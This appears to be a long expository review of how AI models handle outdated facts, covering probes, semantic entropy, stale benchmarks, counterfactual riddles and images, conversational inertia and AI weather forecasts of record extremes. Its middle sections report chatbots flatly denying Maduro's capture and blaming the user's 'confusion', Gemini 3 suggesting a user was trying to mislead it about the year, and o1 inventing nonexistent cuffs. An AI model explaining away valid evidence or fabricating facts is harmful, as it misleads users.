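When asked the plain question, each model favoured the old name in 53% to 54% of all the changes. Conflicts account for only about 13% of those cases in Llama 3.1, the model with the most conflicts, and about 2% in the smallest model. In many of the rest, the model had probably not learned the new name well enough, or at all.

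Putting a date before the plain question made the new name more probable in 61% to 81% of conflicts, while an instruction to give the most up-to-date fact did so in only 15% to 42%. But these figures come from comparing two given names. When the models wrote their answers freely, none of the remedies reliably produced the new name. A detector trained to find conflicts from the model's internal state did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.66.

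Hossain and colleagues suggest that old facts have an advantage because they appear in more of the training text, but they tested this only indirectly. In the three larger models, conflicts were most common for changes in 2020 and 2021. This fits the explanation, since people had less time to write about the new holder before the cutoff.

### How confident outdated answers are

Elbadry and colleagues define temporal drift relative to a given model. A fact has drifted if the right answer at the model's cutoff differs from the right answer on 27 April 2026, which the study treats as the present. A change in 2023 therefore counts as drift for Llama 2 but not for a model trained in 2024.

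The researchers wrote 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts covering heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies. Each question specifies a year between 2010 and 2026. A full, dated list of holders for each fact let them sort the answers into five main states. The examples are from Llama 2.

| State | Changed since the cutoff? | The model names | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
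| Stable-correct | No | The right holder | Carney as head of the Bank of England in 2014 |
| Anachronism | No | An earlier holder | Toshiba as owner of Dynabook in 2020, instead of Sharp |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, instead of Shapiro |
| Stale recall | Yes | A holder who left before the cutoff | Tuchel as coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, instead of Luis Enrique |
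| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody on the list | Bilić as coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026, instead of Jelavić |

An ordinary outdated answer is labeled "obsolete-current", while "stale recall" refers to a name that was already out of date when training ended. Most of the results on confidence concern stale recall.

The study covers six instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more options. Average entropy was 1.12 for right answers, 1.99 for stale recall and 2.93 for confabulation. The models were less confident in outdated answers than in right ones on average, but the entropy values for the two overlapped a lot. An alarm set at the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55% of stale recalls. In about 31% of stale recalls, the model was more confident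 than in the median right answer. That share would be 50% if confidence were no guide at all, so confidence helps a little.

The researchers then tested how well eleven existing methods could tell drifted facts from unchanged ones. Some of these methods use only the output, while others are probes, small classifiers that predict from the network's internal numbers whether an answer is wrong or uncertain. The methods' average AUROCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. A new probe, trained on examples of drifted and unchanged facts, scored 0.83 to 0.95.

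Elbadry and colleagues explain the difference geometrically. A linear probe uses one direction in the space of internal states, and the direction for drift is almost at right angles to those for correctness and uncertainty. Removing those two directions from the internal state changed the drift probe's AUROC by at most 0.001. A method that measures only correctness or uncertainty would therefore miss drift.

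The AUROC scores near 0.5 may understate how useful entropy is. They measure how well entropy separates questions about drifted facts from questions about unchanged ones, whether or not the model answered correctly. The paper classes between 58% and 83% of each model's answers as some kind of confabulation. So many invented answers would make entropy high for both groups, which alone could push the AUROC towards 0.5. The 55% miss rate is more informative for an operator who wants to separate outdated answers from correct ones.

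It is also unclear what the new probe detects. It can't be detecting the change itself, because a model has no information about changes that happened after its training. When the researchers amplified the drift direction inside the network, probability moved between rival holders of the same post. They conclude that the direction encodes competition between possible answers rather than staleness specifically. It may partly pick out posts whose holders change often.

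To rule out such explanations, they gave pairs of models identical questions about facts that had changed between the two models' cutoffs. The probe's score was higher for the model with the earlier cutoff in at least 97.5% of cases, which is good evidence that the post alone doesn't determine the score. But the year in a question may fall after one model's cutoff and before the other's, and the probes may have detected this. The method also needs access to a model's internal states, which customers of a commercial chatbot don't have.

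### When repeated answers agree

Another common check is to put the same question to a model several times and see whether the answers agree. A sophisticated version is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023. As *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) describes it, the method groups the sampled answers by meaning, so that different wordings of one answer count as the same, and then calculates the entropy of the groups:

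H = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the share of samples in each group.

Suppose an operator asks a model ten times who holds an office. If all ten answers name the former holder, they form one group with p = 1, and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. If the model gives five different names twice each, the entropy is −5 × 0.2 × ln 0.2 = 1.61. The check would flag the five names but pass the outdated answer, which gets the same score as ten correct answers.

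The samples all come from the same weights, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the answer. If a model gives the former holder a probability of 99%, ten samples will all name that person about 90% of the time. The check works best when the model is guessing. It may also help when a model has learned both the old and the new fact. Eight answers with the old name and two with the new one have an entropy of 0.50, but an alarm set to catch the five names could easily miss this.

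*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model gives in its most probable response and repeats in all 15 random samples. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 on such errors and 0.88 on inconsistent ones. A score below 0.5 is expected because these errors have zero entropy by definition, while some right answers vary a little. The errors in that test weren't necessarily outdated facts. When Elbadry and colleagues tested outdated facts, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.54.

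### Test sets that reward old answers

Operators may also miss outdated facts because their test is out of date. SelfAware, a 2023 question set, lists China as the correct answer to which country has the most people. India has since overtaken China, so a model that answers "India" loses a point.

In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) picked out the time-sensitive questions in five popular test sets and searched the web for the current answers. As of July 2025, the stored answer differed from the current one for 24% of these questions in Natural Questions, 28% in SelfAware, 37% in both TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, and 64% in BoolQ. Across eight models, between 8% and 24% of answers to these questions were up to date but counted as wrong.

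The figures should be treated with some caution. In a manual check, about 10% of the retrieved answers were wrong, which would make some stored answers look outdated when they aren't. The BoolQ result is particularly odd because its questions have yes-or-no answers, so even random guesses would disagree with the stored answers only about half the time. GPT-4o mini had the highest rate of wrongly penalised answers on four of the five test sets, but the researchers also used it to extract the current answers from web pages, which may have made its own answers more likely to match.

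If two models are equally good except that one has more recent facts, the model with newer facts will score lower on an old test set. An operator who relies on the score may then choose the more outdated model or reject an update that corrects old facts. Dated probe questions avoid this only if somebody keeps their answers current.

### Dates and search results

Developers can put today's date and search results into the prompt, which gives a model newer information without changing its weights. But a model may not use that information consistently. In January 2026, Futurism (2026) asked several chatbots whether 2027 was next year. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, said it was not, correctly gave the current year as 2026, and said next year was 2028. Another time, it gave the current year as 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the free version of ChatGPT 5.2 also began with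 "No" but corrected themselves within the same answer. Gemini 3 answered correctly.

Claude's answer gave the full date, 15 January 2026, right after the wrong "No", so the date was available to it. "No" would have been right at any time in 2025, which suggests that an outdated year influenced the first word. Van Adrichem and colleagues found something similar in open models. Putting a different year in the system prompt changed the year the models stated in 94.6% of cases, but changed the year implied by their verb tenses in only 1.7%. They didn't test these chatbots, however, and the AI Overview's claim that 2028 follows 2026 looks more like a simple reasoning error than an outdated fact.

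By September 2026, chatbots with search could report some very recent news. Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with five questions. All three named the winner of that summer's World Cup and the main new feature of Siri, Apple's voice assistant. ChatGPT answered all five questions correctly, Gemini four, and Claude, which the article identifies only as version 4.6, two. Claude gave the iPhone 17 as the newest iPhone, although Apple had announced the iPhone 18 Pro, and it missed a recent change to Google Home. The test was informal, with only five questions and no version numbers for ChatGPT or Gemini, so it doesn't support a ranking of the products.

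When asked for Anthropic's newest flagship model, Claude wrongly named Claude Opus 5, though it also mentioned the correct model, Claude Fable 5.1. Both models are newer than version 4.6, so Claude almost certainly got their names from search results or other text in the prompt and still chose the wrong one.

A model also has to identify which questions need a search. This is easy when a question contains "newest" or a year, and harder when it doesn't refer to time. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The European Union had adopted 15 as its limit in February 2024, but the model, which had no search, used older and less protective American limits without noting that they might be outdated. Pęzik and colleagues warn that models with search may also fail to identify such questions as time-sensitive.

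Searching can make an answer more outdated if it returns an old page. Each BoolQ question comes with a supporting passage, and many of those passages are years old. Without the passage, Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the current facts more often than it agreed with the dataset's stored answers, by 2.7 percentage points. With the passage, it agreed with the stored answers more often, by 12.2 points. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that language models tend to rely more on the text they are given than on what they learned in training. Operators who add search therefore need to check the dates of the pages it returns as well as whether the model searched.

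## Fluent explanations that protect an outdated belief

When a language model gives an outdated fact, it usually adds reasons, background and advice, which can make the answer look better supported than it is. This can produce two symptoms, which operators need different checks to find.

An answer shows spurious coherence when all of it fits one outdated belief and the model explains away evidence against that belief. This differs from polished incoherence, where the answer reads smoothly but combines old and new facts that contradict each other.

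To test for spurious coherence, an operator can list the wrong claims in an answer and check whether they would all make sense if one particular fact had never changed. If so, the operator can give the model evidence of the change that includes a date. If the model keeps its answer and gives a reason to dismiss good evidence, the answer shows spurious coherence. To test for polished incoherence, the operator can look for two statements in the text that can't both be true, without needing to know which is current.

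### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas. Hours later, Brian Barrett, the executive editor of Wired, asked several chatbots about it. According to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and denied that the United States had invaded Venezuela or captured Maduro.

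In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes more of Barrett's results. ChatGPT attributed the user's "confusion" to sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, or mistaking sanctions and rhetoric for military action. Perplexity, an AI search engine, replied that no credible reporting supported the question's premise and that such claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Claude and Google's chatbot answered correctly.

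Sensational headlines or false rumours would explain why somebody asked about the raid, and both explanations fit the belief that Maduro was still in power. But they are no evidence that the raid didn't happen, because a real raid produces both too.

Perplexity's answer also described Maduro as president "as of late 2025", and CJR calls the answer technically accurate for this reason. That seems generous, since the date applies only to his presidency and the answer's denial of the invasion is undated. Still, the phrase is a clue that the information was at least a few days old.

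The version of ChatGPT that Barrett used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, so it needed a web search to answer correctly. When CJR asked the same question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched and answered correctly. The article therefore attributes the error to the software that decides whether to search. A Perplexity spokesperson similarly told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and devoted less computing power to it.

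It isn't clear when the error disappeared. Marcus found that ChatGPT no longer made it a couple of hours later and inferred that OpenAI had patched it, although by then there was also more news for a search to find. But in a test that Republic World (2026) published on 5 January, ChatGPT cited reports of the capture and still treated them as speculative. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (In That Howling Infinite, 2026), a personal blog post, describes a conversation from that spring in which a chatbot still disputed the capture. These are single conversations with different wording and settings, so they can't establish how common the error was on any given day.

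### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 the day before its release on 18 November 2025. "The model refused to believe me that it is 2025", he wrote on X, in a post quoted in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. He tried several times to prove the date, and the model suggested that he was trying to mislead it.

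According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, Gemini 3's training data ran through 2024 and it had no internet connection at first. Once it could look up the date, its replies acknowledged the year and included an apology. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes this line from its reply: "I am suffering from a massive case of temporal shock right now."

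The same belief can be present without affecting the visible answer. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a LessWrong forum essay, describes asking Gemini 3 to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI. A summary of the model's reasoning treated the text as a "purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date", then turned to flow and clarity. According to the essay, most of its experiments are easy to repeat. In another online discussion, *Gemini's hypothetical present*, a commenter speculates that this may be a side effect of making the model resist prompt injection, in which attackers plant text to take control of a model.

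### When doubt is reasonable

A chatbot that accepted every surprising claim would be easy to fool. *After Nicolás Maduro's capture, AI-generated images and videos go viral* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that fakes of the event spread on social media. One showed soldiers in fatigues escorting Maduro, but the agents in authentic pictures weren't wearing fatigues. A chatbot would have been right to doubt that picture, even though the capture was real.

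Bayes' rule gives a way to separate reasonable doubt from explaining away:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | it happened) / P(evidence | it did not happen)

Suppose that, from data ending in 2024, the odds of such a capture by January 2026 are 1 to 999. A user mentions it without giving a source, and such a message is 50 times as likely if the capture happened as if it didn't. The odds become 50 to 999, or a probability of about 5%. Doubt is reasonable at this point, though a flat denial is still a poor answer when the model could run a search. If the search finds reports from several news agencies that are together 10,000 times as likely if the capture happened, the original odds become 10,000 to 999, or about 91%. (These numbers are invented for the example.)

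Explaining away a report raises the bottom half of the fraction. If every report is just as likely to be misinformation as news, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 999, however many reports come in. A language model may not calculate this internally, but the formula describes the pattern in its answers. An operator can test for this pattern by giving the model a better source and checking whether its answer becomes less certain.

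Gemini 3's doubt about the year is harder to defend. People can use a model only after its training data end, usually months or years later. For a model with data through 2024, 2025 is therefore an ordinary date for a user to give, and the model didn't need a search to treat it as plausible.

### Familiar problems with a changed detail

Anecdotes about chatbots don't show how often this happens, but researchers have measured something similar by changing one detail of a familiar problem so that the usual answer becomes wrong. These tests create the same conflict between a strong old association and new evidence in the prompt, although nothing in the world has changed.

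*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 30 popular riddles and altered versions of them. In one of the originals, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick. The models answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly but 50.7% of the altered ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop. About 91% of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick.

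To check for memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that the familiar answer was interfering with the new one.

One hundred people showed the opposite pattern, scoring 50.5% on the original riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. The comparison on the originals isn't quite fair, because the researchers excluded people's answers to riddles they already knew, while the models had probably seen many of the riddles in training. The models also answered without extended reasoning, though using it might have helped them notice the changes.

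A set of medical questions shows how a model can invent facts to support a routine answer. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 multiple-choice questions in which familiar cues point to the wrong choice. In one, a patient takes a drug that prevents blood clots, which usually suggests a brain bleed, but the patient has no brain. When another question described a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb, OpenAI's o1 followed the usual routine of measuring again and claimed that this could be done on the forehead with special cuffs, which do not exist.

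Five physicians averaged 66%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%. The researchers also asked every question 15 times and used the agreement between answers to measure confidence. By this measure, even the best models were overconfident.

Kim and colleagues designed the questions to cause this kind of error, so the scores don't show how often it would occur in a clinic. They also acknowledge that they haven't formally shown that the questions measure fixation on familiar patterns. The physicians fell for some of the same traps. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

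Images provide a cleaner test because the evidence is visible in the image itself. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang et al., 2025) tested five models on altered pictures of well-known things, such as an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe or a puma with a fifth leg. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of original and altered images. Most of the counts were kept small so that errors wouldn't simply reflect difficulty with counting. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested counting along with other tasks.

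| Test | Right on originals | Right on altered images | Familiar answer given for altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, logos, flags and other patterns, five models | 100% | 17% | 76% |
| Body parts and other small counts, 16 models | 92% | 50% | 39% |
| Counting, GPT-5 | 93% | 15% | 85% |

In the test by Alzahrani and colleagues, people got 97.5% of the altered images right. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 96.9% on the originals, the highest of any model, but only 47.5% on the altered images. A high score on ordinary pictures therefore doesn't show whether a model is counting or recalling.

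The information seems to reach the models. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal numbers from the part of the model that processes images, and it identified the number of legs with 95% accuracy. The full models were right about 2% of the time on the same task. Prompting them to check their answers or to rely only on the image made little difference. Showing them worked examples of altered animals didn't help either, and some models' responses cast doubt on the examples' validity, much as ChatGPT's cast doubt on the news about Maduro.

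Newer remedies have had small effects. When Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models that some images were altered, accuracy rose by 4.3 percentage points. Extended reasoning, which they tried on four open models, added 3.8 points. Models were more likely to give the usual count when something was missing than when something extra was present (64–67% versus 22–36%).

The problem is worse for some images than others. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, GPT-5 correctly answered 85% of questions about altered industrial images, compared with 73% for the originals. Five-legged pumas are also far less plausible than most real changes, so a model might accept a redesigned logo more easily. But an image test gives the model the new evidence, while a chatbot may first have to find it.

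### Earlier answers that survive a correction

The outdated belief can also come from the conversation itself. For example, a user might give a budget, get a plan, and then correct the budget. The model now has the right figure, but the conversation still contains its earlier plan, which used the wrong one.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with maths problems in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*. The first message contained wrong values, and later messages corrected them one at a time. Four small open models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, gave the right final answer in 59% to 81% of cases.

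To find out why conversations failed, the researchers selected problems that the model solved more than 70% of the time when it received all the correct information at once. They had GPT-4o classify the cause of each failure. It traced 70% to 90% of the errors to the model's earlier replies and the rest to new mistakes in the final one. These figures depend on GPT-4o's judgement, and it may not always be clear whether an error was copied or new.

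The final reply usually resembled the one before it, about as closely when the conversation ended in a wrong answer as when it ended in a right one, so the models weren't keeping only the good parts of their earlier work. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, also found that models imitate their own previous replies, and more strongly when the context is longer.

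Chen and colleagues then trained the models to answer more as they would if all the information came in one message. Accuracy after corrections rose to between 64% and 90%. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded right answers in the same kind of conversation, reached 62% to 88%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the new method.

An operator can run a similar comparison without any training. If the model still gives a doubtful answer after being corrected, the operator can open a new conversation and put all the current facts in the first message. A different answer suggests that the conversation history was the problem, but answers also vary by chance, so repeating the test a few times helps. If the answer stays the same, the model may have learned an outdated belief in training, or the answer may be right.

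### Checking a text for contradictions

After a correction, an AI system can also write a fluent reply that contradicts itself, repeating the new value but keeping a calculation that used the old one. Claude's answer about 2027 had a similar fault, because it put a wrong "No" next to a date in 2026.

Suppose the courier firm asks a language model for a short report on what it owes drivers for using their own vans. Last year's rate was 45p a mile. The model writes:

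> The mileage allowance is now 50p a mile. In May, drivers claimed 12,000 miles, of which 7,000 were on the east bank and 5,000 on the west bank. The allowance for the month is £5,400, made up of £3,150 for the east bank and £2,250 for the west bank.

To check the report, an accountant lists each figure with its unit and the period it covers, and writes down how the figures should relate. The miles on the two banks should add up to the total miles, and the two payments to the total payment. Each payment should equal the miles multiplied by the rate.

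| Check | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Miles | 7,000 + 5,000 = 12,000 | Agrees with the report |
| Payments | £3,150 + £2,250 = £5,400 | Agrees with the report |
| Total at the stated rate | 12,000 × £0.50 = £6,000 | The report gives £5,400 |
| Rate implied by the total | £5,400 / 12,000 = £0.45 | Last year's rate |

The first two checks find nothing because the model used the old rate consistently. The third finds a £600 difference, and the fourth suggests where it came from. Dividing each bank's payment by its miles also gives 45p, so a random arithmetic error is unlikely.

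The check proves that the stated rate doesn't fit the payments, but not which is wrong. The firm might have cancelled the increase, or the claims might be for trips in March, before the new rate took effect. If 2,000 of the miles were from March and the rest at the new rate, the right total would be £900 + £5,000 = £5,900. The accountant has to look up the rate and the trip dates before correcting anything.

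If the report had given the rate as 45p, it would have passed every check in the table. The text would have had no contradictions, but the total would have been the same wrong figure. An operator could have found the mistake only by checking the current rate in an outside source, such as the firm's pay policy.

The method also works on claims without numbers. For a dispatch plan, the operator can record "bridge: closed, Monday" from the first paragraph and "bridge: in use, Monday" from the route further down. Comparing every pair of claims quickly becomes impractical, since 40 claims make 780 pairs, but grouping claims by subject avoids most of these comparisons. Each claim also needs a date, because a report can name two people as head of the same depot without contradicting itself if one replaced the other in April.

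## Forecasts that return to an old baseline

A forecasting model can have this week's figures and still predict a return to an old baseline, meaning the level, range or average that was normal before a change. The fault is easiest to see in economic models that correct towards an equilibrium, where a single equation produces it. Some researchers also see it in AI weather models, but others dispute the evidence, partly because even a perfect forecast can produce a similar pattern of errors.

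### Correcting towards the wrong level

An equilibrium-correction model has a long-run level, and each forecast moves part of the way from the current value back to it. In *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, Clements and Hendry (2010) call a change in that level a location shift. Such a shift causes systematic forecast failure, with large errors that are repeatedly in the same direction.

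Suppose a shop's weekly sales have varied around 100 for years. Its model forecasts next week's sales, y(t+1), from this week's, y(t):

y(t+1) = 100 + 0.8 × (y(t) − 100)

The 0.8 means four fifths of any gap from 100 remains a week later. Then a competitor closes, and sales settle at 130. The model's forecast for next week is 100 + 0.8 × 30 = 124. To forecast further ahead, it applies the same rule repeatedly, so the gap of 30 shrinks to 30 × 0.8^h after h weeks. The five-week forecast is 109.8.

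The model also gives a 95% interval for each forecast. If the weekly random errors have a standard deviation of 2, the standard deviation for h weeks ahead is

2 × √(1 + 0.8² + 0.8⁴ + … + 0.8^(2(h−1))),

which is 3.15 for five weeks. The interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the forecast.

| Weeks ahead | Forecast | Error, if sales stay at 130 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
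| 1 | 124.0 | −6.0 | 120.1 to 127.9 |
| 2 | 119.2 | −10.8 | 114.2 to 124.2 |
| 5 | 109.8 | −20.2 | 103.7 to 116.0 |
| 10 | 103.2 | −26.8 | 96.7 to 109.7 |

The errors all have the same sign and grow with the horizon. None of the intervals includes 130. They widen with the horizon, but at each horizon they are no wider than before the competitor closed, because the formula for their width doesn't use current sales.

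A week later, sales are 130 again and the model forecasts 124 again. The model uses the new measurement, which a badly tuned filter in a machine controller might ignore, but it treats the extra 30 as temporary every time. On a chart that shows each week's forecasts as a line starting from that week's sales, the lines all slope down towards 100 while sales stay level. Timberlake, which sells econometrics software, calls such charts "hedgehog graphs".

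Kang and colleagues found that neural networks can also drift towards a constant, but here the return to 100 is part of the equation, and it was useful for years. The forecasts would be right if the extra sales came from the usual kind of temporary disturbance.

A run of errors with the same sign can help tell these cases apart. If the model is still right, its one-week errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, so the probability that ten in a row share a sign is 1 in 512. A run of five-week errors is weaker evidence, because forecasts made in consecutive weeks share four weeks of random events. Sequential tests make this comparison more systematically. An analyst should also check the errors from before the suspected change, since a model that was always biased produces the same run.

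### Finding the new level

A location shift doesn't always begin with an obvious change in level. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2023), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, point out that a change in how a series responds to its own past can cause one too. The shop's equation is the same as

y(t+1) = 20 + 0.8 × y(t),

and its long-run level is 20 / (1 − 0.8) = 100. Raising the 20 to 26 moves that level to 130. But so does leaving the 20 alone and raising the 0.8 to about 0.846, for example because new customers are slightly more likely to come back the following week. If the average were zero, the same change in persistence wouldn't move it at all.

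If nobody knows the new level, one remedy is to stop the model from returning to any level. Timberlake recommends differencing, in which the model forecasts changes instead of levels. The simplest version uses this week's sales as next week's forecast. This forecast is wrong once, when sales jump to 130, and then correct while they stay there.

The remedy makes forecasts less accurate in quiet times, when sales do return to 100. For the shop, the standard deviation of the error rises only from 2 to 2.1 for one-week forecasts, but from 3.1 to 3.9 for five-week forecasts.

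Another remedy, intercept correction, adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. Last week's forecast was 6 too low, so the corrected forecast is 124 + 6 = 130, and adding 6 at every step gives 130 for all later weeks. But the latest error also contains random noise, so in quiet times the correction raises the standard deviation of the one-week error to 2.8. The method can also overshoot. If sales jump from 100 to 130 in a single week, that week's error is 30 and the next corrected forecast is 124 + 30 = 154.

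Both remedies also do badly after a one-week promotion, because they carry the high sales forward.

### AI weather models and broken records

Conventional weather forecasts come from equations for the physics of the atmosphere. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather, and on average they now match or beat the physics-based forecasts. But they may have trouble when the weather is more extreme than anything in their training data.

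Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested this on heat, cold and wind. They took past weather from ERA5, a reconstruction that combines observations with a forecasting model. A later value counted as a record if it was more extreme than every value from 1979 to 2017 for the same calendar month and the same cell of a global grid. In 2020, land outside Antarctica had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These are far from independent, because a single heatwave can break the record in many neighbouring cells.

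Over all cases in 2020, three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, mostly had smaller errors than HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. But in record-breaking cases, HRES had smaller errors at nearly every lead time (how far ahead a forecast is made), and the difference was largest at short lead times.

The AI models also forecast too few records. They generally predicted temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold ones, and this bias grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record. HRES had much less of this bias. Zhang and colleagues write that the AI models behave as if they had "an implicit (soft) cap", and suggest that the cap lies around the most extreme value in the training data.

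If this is right, the old baseline is the edge of the past range rather than its average. The problem would grow, because a warming climate keeps breaking heat records. The laws of physics haven't changed, though, so this is closer to covariate shift than to concept drift.

### The forecaster's dilemma

The way researchers choose cases could also explain a bias that grows with the record margin, even if the forecaster were perfect.

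Suppose the outcome each day is the sum of a signal, which the forecaster knows in advance, and noise, which nobody can know. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The best forecast of the average outcome is the signal.

Among the days when the outcome was 4, signal and noise each contributed 2 on average, because they vary equally. The perfect forecasts for those days therefore average 2, which is 2 too low. For days when the outcome was 6, they average 3, which is 3 too low. The underprediction grows in proportion to the outcome, although nothing limits what the forecaster can predict.

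The bias disappears if an analyst groups the days by forecast instead. On days when the forecast is 4, the noise averages zero, so the outcomes average 4. The shop's model fails this check because, after the competitor closes, weeks with a forecast of about 124 have sales of about 130.

Judging forecasts only on extreme days can also reward exaggeration. Suppose a rival forecaster doubles every signal. On days with an outcome of 4, the rival's mean squared error is 2 and the perfect forecaster's is 4.5. Over all days, the rival's is still 2, but the perfect forecaster's is 1. Lerch and colleagues (2017) named this problem the forecaster's dilemma. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) centers on it. Zhang also led the original study.

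In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that an ideal forecast of the mean, whatever information it uses, is too low on average for outcomes above a threshold, and that raising the threshold never reduces this bias. The AI models in the original study each give a single forecast, and training to minimise squared error pushes such a forecast towards the mean. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore argue that the growing bias isn't by itself evidence of a cap.

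A forecast of the mean also predicts too few records. In the example, the outcome exceeds 4 about once in 430 days, while the signal alone does so only about once in 32,000 days.

But the selection effect doesn't explain why HRES did better on the same records. HRES is a single simulation, so in the simplest case its forecast would be the signal plus independent noise. On days with an outcome of 4, those forecasts would also average 2. The selection effect should also be weakest at short lead times, when there is less noise, yet HRES had its largest advantage there.

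Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) report in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that HRES forecast higher temperatures than the average of the European Centre's own ensemble, a set of about 50 simulations, in more than 80% of heat records. They attribute this to a single simulation not shrinking towards the mean. But an ordinary member of the ensemble should be above the average only about half the time, so HRES must have run hotter, had better information about those days, or benefited from the data that the researchers used as the truth.

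### The original study's own checks

To address this dilemma, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on cases in which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still had smaller errors, although this comparison included far fewer cases.

They also compared precision, the share of forecast records that occurred, with recall, the share of actual records that a model forecast. To do so, they shifted each model's forecasts up or down by varying amounts, which compensates for a model that is simply too cautious. HRES had higher precision at the same recall. This is probably their best answer to the dilemma, because false alarms lower precision, so a forecaster would gain little by exaggerating.

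However, all these results depend on which data are treated as the truth. Observations don't cover every grid cell, so researchers usually compare forecasts with a reconstruction. In the main comparison, the reference for the AI models was ERA5, which they were also trained on, and the reference for HRES was its own starting conditions. This is standard practice, and it avoids penalising a model for differences between the two datasets. For the operational AI models, Zhang and colleagues used the HRES starting conditions as well, and HRES still performed better.

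Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid and changed only the reference. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) of two-day forecasts for records in ERA5.

| | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against HRES starting conditions | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against HRES starting conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
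| GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 °C | 1.42 °C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
| FuXi | 1.42 °C | 1.49 °C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

For heat, HRES goes from worst to best even though the forecasts and the selected cases are the same. The ranking also reverses for heat records that both HRES and an AI model forecast. The original study checked such cases using the HRES starting conditions, so the check may have favoured HRES.

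The wind result is more robust because HRES is ahead under either reference. But among wind records that both kinds of model had forecast, Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the AI models had smaller errors against ERA5.

The two references differ on which records occurred. On this grid, ERA5 has 7,754 heat records for 2020 and the HRES starting conditions have 4,102, but only 2,548 appear in both.

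### Misses and false alarms

Biegert and colleagues tested forecasts for 2022, using the HRES starting conditions as the reference for every model. The models made different kinds of mistakes on heat.

| | Heat records missed | Forecast records that didn't happen | Forecast records per actual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
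| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES forecast 50% more heat records than occurred, so some of its advantage on observed heat records may come from forecasting records too often. That doesn't explain its advantage on cold and wind records, where it forecast about the right number and still missed fewer than the AI models did.

When Biegert and colleagues scored only the observed records, HRES generally came first, as in the original study. They then used a score that also counts false alarms, and HRES came last at longer lead times. But that score penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, and someone deciding whether to open cooling centres might well prefer the opposite weighting.

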